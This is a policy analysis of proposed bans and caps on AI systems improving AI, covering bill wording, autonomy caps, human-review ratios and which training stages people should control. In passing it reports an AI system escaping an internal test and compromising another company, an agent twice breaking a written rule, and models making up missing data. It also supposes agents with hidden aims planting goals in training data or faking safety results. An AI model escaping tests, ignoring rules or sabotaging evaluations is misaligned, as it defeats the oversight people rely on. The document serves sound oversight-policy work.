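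The change was probably wise. Today's best models already match skilled people at a broad range of written work, so the early definition might have permanently outlawed products that millions of people use. The phrase "cannot fully control" could also have covered them, given what OpenAI's agents did in July.

Neither half of the definition mentions self-improvement, and it is unclear how directly the bill deals with it. Casar said in the release that the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". But Stan reports that the official section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for, which is a much weaker requirement than halting it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* mentions restrictions on certain dangerous capabilities, which may be what Casar had in mind. If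 the sponsors want to stop AI from developing AI, they should give that its own clause.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, cites a CNBC report that the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. In a television interview covered in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna described the target as "AI that can train itself", with people no longer doing the training, and said nobody can build this yet. His description fits a closed loop, but "recursively self-improve" can also describe what the leading companies do every day.

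The calls made in September 2026 were worded even more loosely. Volker Türk, the Future of Life Institute and AI Safety Connect all asked for limits on self-improvement. Brakel, responding to a joint statement by heads of state, wanted companies to "immediately limit" its use, a demand that a company could claim to have met by reducing that use only slightly.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders–Casar bill remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Khanna announced his bill only in late September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, though its sponsors could fix the wording before reintroducing it.

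### Whom the bans bind, and what lifts them

| Text | Whom it binds | What lifts the ban | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Nobody directly; it calls for national rules on developers | Human approval and assistance | Restricted market access where national rules fall short |
| *A Narrow Path* | Developers, through national laws | Nothing in the four words | Left to national laws |
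| MIRI's draft treaty | Member states | A safe way to build superintelligence | Sanctions are one possible tool against states that stay out |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Any person or company | Nothing | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the right to operate |
| Sanders–Casar pause above 10^25 operations | Any person or company | A fully staffed department with clear rules | As for the ban |
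| Khanna's planned bill | Frontier developers and their staff | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval | Criminal penalties for some acts |
| Calls of September 2026 | Nobody directly; countries would press companies | Research that makes self-improvement safe | None |

These proposals are all often called bans, but they differ in whether and how they would end. A permanent ban has no condition that ends it, although a later legislature could repeal it. A ban until safeguards exist ends for everyone once some condition is met. A ban on acting without approval stays in force indefinitely, but particular people or projects can get permission to do what it forbids.

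Only the superintelligence provisions of the Sanders–Casar bill are permanent. Its pause on advanced AI would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition is odd because it depends on the department's staffing and rules rather than on any finding about safety. A president could end the pause sooner by staffing the department quickly and approving minimal rules, while Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the last few posts. A company might also spend years in court over whether a department with a vacancy counts as "fully staffed".

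Brakel and Türk would lift their limit once researchers had made self-improvement safe. Scher and colleagues set a similar condition for their MIRI treaty and think it could take decades to meet. A scientific condition is closer to the actual worry, but someone has to decide when the science is good enough, and the September calls don't specify who. An executive council that starts with the United States and China would govern the MIRI treaty, so the two countries with the most to gain from lifting the ban would also have the most say over it.

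When a ban of this sort ends, it ends for careless and careful companies alike. Requiring approval avoids that, because an agency can refuse one company and permit another. The Beijing statement requires "human approval" but does not specify whose. It could come from a government inspector or from the engineer who started the job, and an engineer's approval would hardly restrain a company that wanted to go ahead.

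Khanna's bill would require both federal safeguards and, once those exist, an agency's approval of the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls this a temporary ban, but only the general prohibition would end. A company without approval would still be breaking the law. On paper, this is the best of the arrangements, because it doesn't rely on a company to approve itself or on everyone being safe by a single date.

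After the Sanders–Casar pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and the Los Angeles Times reports that their systems would need approval before deployment. Neither requirement specifically addresses how a company develops its next model. Unless the department's rules covered this, a company with a charter could run a closed loop internally for months before it had anything to deploy.

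### Penalties

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act compare its 20-year maximum prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who recklessly violate the law. The act would also impose what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide, a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected to the violation.

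Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. That test is sensible for an executive who has read a worrying safety report, but it works badly with a definition as loose as "exceeds human performance across most domains", because a developer can't count the domains in advance. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person couldn't tell what it forbids, and a defendant facing 20 years in prison would surely challenge the ban on that ground.

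Khanna's bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. These are good acts to punish because they are specific and leave evidence. People who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would also face penalties. But if "deploy" means release to customers, the reported list contains no penalty for running a self-improving system inside the company, where it would do its work. Someone who ran a closed loop with all the logs and kill switches on might break the ban without committing any of the listed crimes.

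Financial liability can also deter companies. Khanna would require them to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and Brakel warns governments not to give AI companies a liability shield. An insurer could well scrutinize a company more closely than a prosecutor would, or at least sooner. Insurance is much less useful against a disaster that would also bankrupt the insurer.

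All of these penalties depend on somebody discovering the violation. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, sponsored by Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, would have the government track how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own. Whitesides's office says that when an AI system escaped an internal test the month before and compromised another company, no federal agency knew about it in advance. The bill wouldn't stop anyone from letting AI improve itself, but an agency enforcing a ban would need much the same information.

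### Five test cases

Suppose a company uses AI in five ways while it works on a new frontier model:

- An engineer asks a coding assistant for a faster version of some training code, reads the result and accepts it.
- A tuning program tries 200 combinations of training settings on small models and picks the best one for the main run.
- The company's current model writes a million practice problems and marks the answers, and its successor trains on them.
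- Researchers set a goal at 6 p.m., agents design and run 300 small training experiments overnight, and the researchers read a summary in the morning.
- Agents propose a change, train a new model, test it and set it to work on the next change, forty times a day. Once a day, an employee spends ten minutes on the whole batch and signs a form.

A sensible ban on unapproved self-improvement would allow the coding assistant and the tuning program but prohibit the loop with the daily signature. In that loop, the employee has 15 seconds for each model, and 39 of the 40 have already helped make another model before the employee signs. The training data and the overnight experiments are harder to judge because they give AI real influence over the next model, but people still decide whether to use the results.

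The three wordings that try to describe self-improvement give these answers, with Khanna's split into the phrase in the reported bill and the description he gave on television:

| Case | Beijing statement | No AIs improving AIs | "Recursively self-improve" | "AI that can train itself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Allowed | Banned | Unclear | Allowed |
| Tuning program | Allowed | Banned if the program counts as AI | Allowed | Allowed |
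| Training data | Allowed if people approve its use | Banned | Banned if each model does it for the next | Unclear |
| Overnight experiments | Unclear | Banned | Unclear | Allowed |
| Daily signature | Unclear | Banned | Banned | Unclear |

ControlAI's four words are far too broad to serve as a law by themselves. They would cover an assistant that speeds up an engineer's code, and possibly the automatic tuning that researchers used long before chatbots existed. Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, would be in breach as soon as the law took effect, and so would its competitors. Prosecutors would then have to choose whom to charge, which gives officials the discretion that a simple ban is supposed to remove.

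The Beijing wording works better for everyday work, because a person plainly approves and assists. How it applies to the overnight experiments is much less certain. The researchers approved a goal at 6 p.m., but they did not approve any of the 300 experiments, and nobody assisted overnight. The company can say that no AI system has improved yet if the agents only produce a report, but that defence is weaker if they also write the winning change into the code for the next training run.

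In the daily-signature case, "assistance" is a more useful word than "approval", because the signature is explicit human approval however little the signer knows, but it is hard to call it assistance. Still, the company could easily give the employee a small chore, such as restarting a crashed server, and claim to have met both requirements.

The reach of Khanna's bill depends almost entirely on whether it defines "recursively". The tuning program would be allowed on either reading, because it improves a model without improving itself. Using models to write training data is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, because each model teaches a stronger one, which then writes the next set of problems. If the bill instead used the description Khanna gave on television, companies could continue this practice, but the bill might also allow the loop in which an employee authorises the training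 every afternoon. A lawyer would argue that the employee's approval means the system isn't training itself.

The two texts based on computing power don't distinguish between the cases. If the new model needs 5 × 10^25 operations, MIRI's treaty and the Sanders–Casar pause would both stop the project, even in the case of the engineer with the coding assistant. This is deliberate, since both are meant to stop more powerful models however companies make them. Going by the summaries, though, the pause could also stop a developer from retraining an existing model to remove a dangerous fault. The new department is supposed to supervise such repairs, but the pause would start before the department existed.

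Below its compute threshold, the Sanders–Casar bill could let a company run a closed loop that produced models near the 2025 frontier during the pause, unless the bill's other provisions on dangerous capabilities stopped it. Scher and colleagues give the examples of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025 that used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. Both would be over the limit in the MIRI treaty but under the one in the bill.

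Even MIRI's lower limits depend on whether an inspector counts operations per run or in total. A loop that made 1,000 training runs of 9 × 10^21 operations would use 9 × 10^24 in total, nine times the treaty's absolute limit, though no single run would be large enough to need approval. Stopping it would then depend on the treaty's ban on algorithm research. The treaty would also keep any group of chips larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, in monitored facilities. If each H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster couldn't build a frontier model in any reasonable time, but it could test many ideas for better algorithms.

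### Mending the wordings

Most of these faults are fairly simple to fix. The Beijing statement could name who must approve, and replace "be able to" with a duty on developers to lock their systems out of the training process. ControlAI's principle needs an exception for improvements that a person has chosen. Scher and colleagues could count linked training runs together. They could also make whoever controls the chips responsible for any research that AI does on them, so that nobody could claim a research ban applies only to human researchers.

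Sanders and Casar's bill needs a separate clause on closed loops that applies below 10^25 operations and an exemption for repairs during the pause. It also needs a clearer condition for ending the pause than "fully staffed", such as a named official certifying that specific safety rules are in force. Khanna should define recursive self-improvement in the bill itself, extend the penalties to internal use, and describe the companies it covers by what they train. According to the reported summary, the new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which leaves out Meta and any new companies.

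A common weakness in the texts that address self-improvement directly is that they ask what a *model* is or does. It is easier to describe the process that a company runs. A repaired clause might read:

> No one may run a process in which an AI system chooses changes to the training of an AI model, and the resulting model then helps choose further changes, unless a named person has first decided to let that particular model do so.

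This clause doesn't cover the engineer with the coding assistant, because the engineer chooses the change. It doesn't cover the tuning program either, because the models it tunes don't choose anything. It covers the model that writes training data, since a set of practice problems is a change to training, but the company needs only one approval per generation, before the successor starts writing its own problems. Agents can run all 300 experiments overnight as long as no model they train joins the work before a person agrees.

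The loop with the daily signature breaks the clause 39 times a day. The company could comply by slowing the loop to one new model a day, so that each model gets its own signature. The clause would then permit the loop, and the loop's safety would depend on what the signer knew and whether they could realistically refuse, which are questions of checkpoint design.

The clause refers to a person but doesn't specify who employs them. For a frontier model, legislators could also require an agency's agreement, as Khanna proposes, but they would probably not want an agency to rule on every small experimental model.

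The repaired clause is too narrow in at least one way, because an agent can get better at research without any training, by rewriting its own instructions or building better tools. The Beijing phrase "improve itself" covers this. Adding "tools" to the clause would cover it too, but it would also cover every agent that writes a short script to rename files. A reasonable compromise might be to cover only the instructions and tools that agents keep and share after a task ends.

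The wording is also too broad, because it sets no minimum size. A student who lets a program breed tiny neural networks for a class project, with each generation helping to design the next, would break the law. Legislators could exempt processes that use less than 10^20 operations in total, which is about two days of computing on a single H100 under the same assumption as before. Nobody has shown that this limit is safe, and it would need to come down as algorithms improved.

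## Capping the share of research done autonomously

Even a well-worded ban on closed loops would let agents run hundreds of experiments overnight, as long as a person made the decisions between one model and the next. An autonomy cap would limit how much of this work agents may do.

No US law or bill appears to cap the percentage of AI research done autonomously. Anyone drafting such a cap would have to decide what counts as autonomous work, what total to divide it by, what period to measure it over, what percentage to allow, and what happens to a company that exceeds the cap.

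### Building a percentage cap

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI agents complete 20,000 of the 100,000 expert-hours of research each quarter without a human decision. The autonomous share is 20%, so the laboratory complies with a 25% cap.

The figure of 20,000 depends on which human decisions count. Suppose a researcher sets a goal in the evening and agents work on it all night. A lenient rule would treat the goal as a human decision that covers everything the agents do afterwards. A stricter rule would count the night's work as autonomous unless a person saw the results and then decided whether to use them. The stricter rule seems better, because nobody can make a meaningful decision about experiments that the agents haven't designed yet.

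The total matters just as much. If the drafter divides autonomous work by the agents' work alone, the laboratory's share is 20,000 out of 70,000, or 29%, and it breaks the cap. Dividing by all the work is more lenient, and it also lets the company earn more autonomy by doing more of anything else. If *c* is the cap and *S* is the amount of work that involves a human decision, the most autonomous work the company may do is:

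*A* = *S* × *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

Under a 25% cap, every three extra hours of supervised work allow one more hour of autonomous work. The laboratory could have its agents spend 30,000 expert-hours tidying old code under light supervision and gain 10,000 autonomous hours for its most ambitious research. A drafter could prevent this by dividing autonomous hours by the hours that people work, which agents can't inflate. The allowance would then grow only when the laboratory hired more people.

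A long accounting period would allow bursts of autonomy. Under a 25% annual cap, a laboratory that does 100,000 hours of research each quarter could run for three months without any human decisions, as long as it did no autonomous research in the other nine. Measuring over a rolling 30 days would prevent this, though one large experiment could then push a small laboratory over the limit.

Nobody has published evidence that a 25% cap is safer than a 40% cap, or that a 15% cap is much safer still. A cap's effect also depends on how the drafter defines autonomous work. In August, Anthropic's index put AI-led work at 26% and fully autonomous work at zero, so a 25% cap on AI-led work would have required a slight cut, while the same cap on fully autonomous work would have let it grow from zero to 25%. A cap of 1% or 2% on fully autonomous work might be a reasonable start, since it would restrict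 companies little today and they would have to argue for each increase.

The rule also has to specify how a company gets back under the cap. If 30,000 of the laboratory's 100,000 research hours were autonomous, it could comply by cutting about 6,700 of them or by adding 20,000 hours of supervised work. Adding work would leave all the autonomous research in place, so the law should require a cut. Because a fine alone would probably let a rich company buy extra autonomy, the law could deduct the excess from the next period's allowance and stop agents from starting new unsupervised projects in the meantime.

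### What happens when the laboratory grows

Suppose the laboratory's total work doubles in the next quarter to 200,000 expert-hours, and its autonomous work rises to 50,000. Its share is now 25%, so it still complies, although it does 2.5 times as much autonomous work as before. A percentage cap keeps autonomous work in proportion to other work but doesn't stop it from growing. If each autonomous hour carries some chance of putting an unnoticed fault into the next model, there are now 2.5 times as many chances for that to happen.

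An absolute cap of 25,000 autonomous expert-hours per quarter would allow the original 20,000 hours and prohibit half of the 50,000. But a small laboratory that did 10,000 expert-hours of work in total could do all of it autonomously. A law could deal with both cases by applying whichever limit is lower, 25% of the work or 25,000 hours. The law would also have to treat companies under common ownership as one, or a large developer could divide its research among subsidiaries and claim an allowance for each.

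Expert-hours are estimates, so a company can't meter them during the work. It can meter the compute its agents use, and its computing cluster could refuse new agent jobs once they had used up the allowance. This would be much more reliable than a written instruction. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter post critical of Anthropic and written by someone who runs coding agents every day, describes an agent that twice broke a rule written in capital letters. The post concludes that written rules are only requests, while restrictions built into the code work like laws.

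A fixed compute cap, however, allows more autonomous work as models become more efficient. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the amount of work steady, and companies would probably contest every reduction.

### Requiring human review in proportion to output

A third kind of cap would set a minimum ratio of human review to AI output. For example, a company might have to provide one hour of review for every ten expert-hours of work by its agents. The laboratory's agents produce 70,000 expert-hours, so it would need 7,000 hours of review, or 14 full-time reviewers working 500 hours a quarter each. If the laboratory doubles its total output and people still do 30,000 hours, its agents produce 170,000 expert-hours and it needs 34 reviewers.

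| Form of cap | Original quarter | After output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of all work | Complies, at 20% | Complies, at 25% |
| 25,000 autonomous expert-hours | Complies, with 20,000 | Breaks the cap, with 50,000 |
| One hour of review per ten expert-hours of agent output | Needs 14 reviewers | Needs 34 reviewers |

Of the three, only the review ratio directly addresses whether people can keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, estimates that if automation made AI development 30 times as fast, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review and oversight. For the invented laboratory, that would mean 420 reviewers. Its people do 30,000 hours of research, equal to about 60 full-time jobs, so it would need about seven reviewers for every full-time researcher.

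The estimate is illustrative and assumes that a given amount of work takes at least as long to review as before. Review could become faster if agents documented their work well, or slower because more advanced experiments are harder to understand and a reviewer may have to work out what an agent was trying to do. Anthropic already describes human review of code as a bottleneck, so even a modest ratio might slow a leading company considerably.

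The rule must state whether checking done by other AI systems counts toward the ratio. If it does, a company could meet the ratio without any human review. If only human review counts, reviewers will probably still rely on summaries written by AI, so an hour of review may involve very little independent checking.

A single ratio for all research would also count a change to a chart's colours the same as a change to how a model is rewarded in training. Separate ratios for different kinds of work would be more sensible. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies publish how often people review or intervene in each type of task, and a regulator could use those figures as a starting point.

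Reviewers can easily log hours without reviewing anything carefully. An inspector could test them by planting known faults in the agents' output and counting how many the reviewers find. If they found only a tenth of the faults, doubling the required hours would be less useful than giving them smaller batches or better training.

### Lowering the figure without changing the work

A company can get under a cap by changing its research or its records, and changing the records is usually cheaper. It could do this by splitting projects into smaller tasks. To keep paperwork down, a law might count only autonomous tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. If 15,000 of the laboratory's 20,000 autonomous hours came from 40-hour projects, the laboratory could split each project into ten four-hour tasks and have one agent pass its results to the next. Its recorded share would fall from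 20% to 5% at most, though the agents would do the same work.

A better rule would treat tasks as one project whenever one task's results feed into another without a human decision in between. Companies would need to log where each task's inputs came from. They might resist the extra logging, but the logs would also help them trace faults.

Nominal approvals take even less effort and could bring the recorded share down to zero. After its output doubles, the laboratory has 50,000 hours of autonomous research. If it divided them into four-hour tasks and paid someone to spend ten seconds approving each one, the approvals would take about 35 hours, less than one person's working week.

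Under the law, an approval could count only if the reviewer had seen the result, had enough time to read it and had the power to reject it. Inspectors could also ask reviewers to explain a random sample of their approvals, because a reviewer who can't describe what they approved has exercised little judgment. Approving everything doesn't by itself show carelessness, since the work may be good.

The figures a company reports to a regulator might also differ from those it uses itself. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic has one safety framework to comply with California law and a separate one of its own, and worries that companies will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real". Having two frameworks doesn't prove deception, but it is a good reason for a law to give inspectors the company's original logs as well as its calculated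 percentage.

All of these methods become more attractive as the cap gets tighter. Companies would probably report fairly honestly under a cap they could meet easily, but it would restrain them very little. Before imposing a tight cap, a government could require companies to report the figure for a year without any penalty, which would show what normal records look like. But companies that expected the cap to be based on those reports might inflate the figures to get a higher starting level.

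### Proposals that come near a cap

The closest published proposal to such a cap may be the one from Hastings-Woodhouse, who considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work). A board of technical experts, whose decisions would be legally binding, would have to approve a plan before the project used AI systems that could greatly speed up its research. The plan would specify how much authority AI systems could have and how much acceleration was acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse also calls for a "hard limit" on the speed-up from models used inside the project, but doesn't propose a number.

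Capping the autonomous share of research is different from capping its speed. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. If so, a company could cut its autonomous share to zero and keep most of the speed-up, so an autonomy cap would do little to stop progress from outpacing oversight. It is better suited to reducing the risk that agents put something no person has examined into a successor.

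Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* would treat as very dangerous any AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast. If the compute needed to train a model of a given quality had been halving every 12 months, it would then halve every four months. An early warning would be three years' worth of progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic was also about a doubling, but of progress on clearly specified tasks rather than software progress.

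The closest proposal to rationing compute comes from Fist and colleagues, who propose encouraging companies to move it away from the riskiest automated research. They also want companies to disclose the ratio of compute used for experiments designed by AI to compute used for those designed by people. A regulator could cap that ratio, but could enforce the cap only if companies had to report their figures. Fist and colleagues advise against a legal requirement and recommend that companies publish the figures voluntarily.

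Existing and proposed laws wouldn't fill this gap, because a regulator could receive every disclosure they require and still not know what share of a company's research was autonomous. Fist and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make frontier developers publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but don't require disclosures specific to automated research. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have developers send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, without prompting, showed that it could materially speed up or automate AI research.

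Some people in the industry would object to a cap in principle. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal view by a writer who works at OpenAI, expresses concern that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a sickness. It also supports laws to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". A cap on work done without a human decision is compatible with both views if the law defines a decision strictly. A cap on all AI-assisted work would be much harder to defend, because it would penalise a researcher who used AI and checked the result carefully.

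### Whether safety research should count

If safety research counted towards the cap, it would compete with commercial research for a limited allowance and would probably lose. Safety already gets only a small share of the compute that Anthropic uses for AI-driven research. A cap that slowed safety and capabilities equally would also defeat Amodei's purpose in slowing down, which is to let risk prevention catch up. This is a strong argument for some kind of exemption.

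A full exemption for safety research would allow a lot of autonomous work above the cap. Suppose the laboratory with 50,000 autonomous hours described 20,000 of them as safety research. Only 30,000 would count toward the cap, so it could add 26,667 hours of autonomous work on capabilities before it reached 25%. About 77,000 of its 227,000 research hours, or roughly a third, would then be autonomous.

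The safety label would often be hard to dispute. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned. That is safety work, but better environments and data could easily make a model more capable too. Anthropic has also moved dozens of employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and security projects, and is moving more than 100 others. If a rule exempted work based on which team did it, a company could exempt a project by having its staff report to a safety team.

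Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar weakness. Amodei's essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge which projects qualify for the wait's safety exemption, but according to Tech Trenches it doesn't promise a log of the jobs that used the new model. Without a log, an evaluator would have to rely on the company's description of each project.

Autonomous safety research can also be dangerous. Agents that study how to detect deception may need access to the monitors that watch other agents, and agents that test safeguards learn where they fail. If a model had aims that nobody had noticed, this would be some of the worst work for it to do without humans making the decisions. An exemption based only on a project's good purpose would remove people from this work.

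A separate allowance for safety research would be safer than exempting it from the cap. The law could let the laboratory do 10,000 autonomous hours of safety research on top of its ordinary cap, if it logged all its jobs and an outside evaluator could reclassify any of them. Safety teams wouldn't have to compete with commercial teams for those hours, and mislabelling other work as safety research could add at most 10,000 hours.

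The law could also count hours from the safety allowance towards the ordinary cap once a company used their results, such as a new training method, to make a more capable model. But this would discourage companies from putting safety improvements into the models that need them most. The law could exempt the hours if someone from outside the project had examined the result and agreed that its main effect was on safety. These reviews would be slow, but a company would need them only for results it wanted to use, which should be far fewer than the experiments its agents had run.

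## Restricting autonomy at particular stages of training

Unlike a simple autonomy cap, a stage restriction sets limits according to the importance of each kind of research work. People make the decisions where a hidden mistake would do the most damage to the successor model, and AI systems may do the rest.

Most of the work in AI development is probably not very dangerous, so restricting autonomy only at particular stages of training could prevent a lot of harm without slowing research much. But someone has to choose the stages, and then stop the autonomy from reappearing elsewhere.

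### Four minimum safeguards

The 2024 Beijing statement said that no AI should improve itself without human approval, but not what a person must do for that approval to mean anything. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, try to fill this gap. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and it proposes four safeguards for frontier developers:

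- They should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even when AI does much of this work.
- They should have robust tools to detect agents that badly misuse compute, for example by starting a training run that nobody authorised.
- They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research.
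- If rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible, their security should be good enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical software.

Developers should have the understanding and compute tools in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic would be well past that point if its staff are even close to right that AI makes them 12 times as productive. Disclosure and security become necessary by the time agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training.

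The safeguard on understanding is the most relevant to restricting autonomy at particular stages of training. It requires people to understand the training process, the safety measures and the experiments that test for risks, though they don't have to do the work themselves. They also shouldn't let AI systems judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

Clymer and colleagues worry that an agent with aims of its own could plant dangerous goals in training data, fake the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report another model's harmful behaviour when acting as a judge. An honest mistake in any of these tasks could do similar damage, so the case for the safeguard doesn't depend on believing that models will scheme.

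"Thoroughly understand" is hard to enforce, though. One possible test is to ask staff to predict, before small training runs, how a change in the rewards will alter the model's behaviour, then count how often they are right.

### What an unnoticed error would do

There is no agreed ranking of the training stages. A sensible one would depend on how much an unnoticed error would harm the successor, how easily a person could find the error, and how burdensome it would be to keep people doing the work.

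Developers write down how a new model should behave, such as when it should refuse a request or stop and ask for permission. If an AI system edited this document badly, later training would aim at the wrong target, and the resulting model would pass any test based on the same document. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement research describes the general problem that a loop can be honest, stable and well grounded and still be directed at an aim that is no longer worth pursuing. Noticing this requires a viewpoint outside the loop. The document is short enough for a person to read and compare with the previous version, although it's harder to predict how a changed sentence will affect the trained model. Leaving this stage to people would take a few people's time per model generation, which is almost nothing for a large company.

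Rewards and training environments turn the intended behaviour into scores. If an environment lets a coding agent pass by deleting the tests, the model learns to cheat, even if nobody intends it, and may carry the habit into other work. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that rewards based on a model's own confidence gave too much credit to confident mistakes.

A person can read one scoring program fairly easily, but not a hundred thousand. At two hours each, checking 1,000 environments would take one person about a year, and checking 100,000 in the same time would take a hundred people. Checking a random sample would probably find common flaws but miss rare ones. If 1% of 100,000 environments had a flaw, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If an agent had tampered with only ten, a sample that size would have about a 3% chance. It would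 make more sense for people to write the scoring rules and let AI build environments that use them.

The volume problem is even worse for training data. Reading a million practice problems at a minute each would take more than eight years of full-time work. Flawed data could do as much damage as flawed rewards, even without sabotage. In work that Chen and colleagues review, models that trained repeatedly on their own output lost the rarer kinds of example and gradually degenerated. People can't generate all the data themselves, but they can choose the sources, the instructions and the model that generates it. A model that the company has used for a year without trouble is probably safer for this than one it finished last week.

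Errors in a model's architecture, its basic design, are usually much easier to find because they lower scores or slow training, and a program can measure both. AI also already does this work well. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent whose discoveries Google has used in its own AI infrastructure, found faster code for multiplying matrices and ways to simplify chip circuits. Allowing only people to search for better designs would be expensive and would prevent few hidden errors. People should still decide on any design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read, because the scores would not reflect that loss.

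Starting a large training run carries every earlier error into a full-size model, so one restriction is to require a person's approval before the run begins. Large runs are few and easy to see in compute records, so a person can check who ordered them, and waiting for approval adds little time to a run that lasts weeks. The restriction should also cover changes made after approval, because agents could otherwise rewrite the data or the rewards the next day.

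Safety evaluation is the last good chance to catch errors from all the other stages, so an AI evaluator that wrongly passes a model lets all those errors through. There is some direct evidence that current models are poor judges of work done by AI. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark that put seven leading models in situations where the only honest course was to admit failure. The models failed this test 34.2% of the time. When data was missing, all seven made up at least some of it, though some models disclosed this. In another study, AI reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading AI conference. Reviewers who also examined the underlying work found this rating too generous.

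Both studies concern scientific research rather than safety tests. People can't grade millions of test answers by hand, so AI will have to run most of the tests. But people can choose the tests, read many raw results instead of a summary, and decide whether the model is safe enough. This would take experts weeks for each model, but it is probably the best use of their time.

Once a company admits a model to internal use, the model can start working on every other stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff had begun to use for long tasks. It failed in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and later restored limited access. Finding and removing all the code and data a model has already contributed to its successor would be much harder than withdrawing the model. Restricting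 admission takes one decision per model, and its main drawback is delay.

| Stage, in order of priority | Effect of an unnoticed error | Can a person check it? | Cost of keeping it human | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | Earlier errors get through | With difficulty | High | Choice of tests and the verdict |
| Intended behaviour | All later training has the wrong target | Fairly easily | Very low | The whole document |
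| Admission to internal use | A flawed model works on its successor | The decision yes, the evidence less so | Low, apart from delay | The decision |
| Rewards and environments | The model learns bad habits | Only in small numbers | High | The scoring rules |
| Starting a large run | Earlier errors reach a full-size model | Easily | Very low | The start and any later changes |
| Training data | Hidden habits, or lost knowledge | Hardly at all | Prohibitive | Sources, instructions and choice of author |
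| Architecture | Mostly lower scores | Easily, with automatic tests | High | Designs that hide reasoning |

The order is a judgement about where human attention prevents the most harm. If *D* is the damage from an unnoticed error, *a* the chance of one when AI works alone, *b* the chance when people keep the decision, and *t* the hours this takes, the benefit per hour is:

*D* × (*a* − *b*) ÷ *t*

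Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error in either the scoring rules or the training data would do 100 units of damage. If 500 hours spent on the scoring rules cut the chance of an unnoticed error from 10% to 4%, each hour prevents an average of 0.012 units of damage. If 17,000 hours spent reading the data cut the chance only from 10% to 9%, each hour prevents about 0.00006 units, roughly 1/200 as much. Training data therefore ranks low as a use of people's time, even though an error there could be disastrous. A cheap tool that helped people find tampered data would raise its rank.

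### Where automation has gone furthest

The survey by Chen and colleagues, which found few fully closed loops, also sorts its papers by what the AI system improves:

| What the system improves | Papers | Share posted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour while in use, including its instructions and tools | 393 | 74% |
| Itself through training, with data or rewards that it generates | 340 | 69% |
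| The evaluator that defines "better" | 318 | 82% |
| AI research itself | 139 | 76% |
| None of these (theory, limits and safety) | 60 | 57% |

AI systems improve most where their output can be checked reliably. Proof checkers are the most dependable check, followed by tests that run the code, AI judges, and finally a model's own confidence. Automation has therefore gone furthest in programming, mathematics and the design of efficient algorithms. This is reassuring because errors are also easiest to find in these areas.

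The most automated example of training in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran all the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. People had set the objective and the range of changes it could try.

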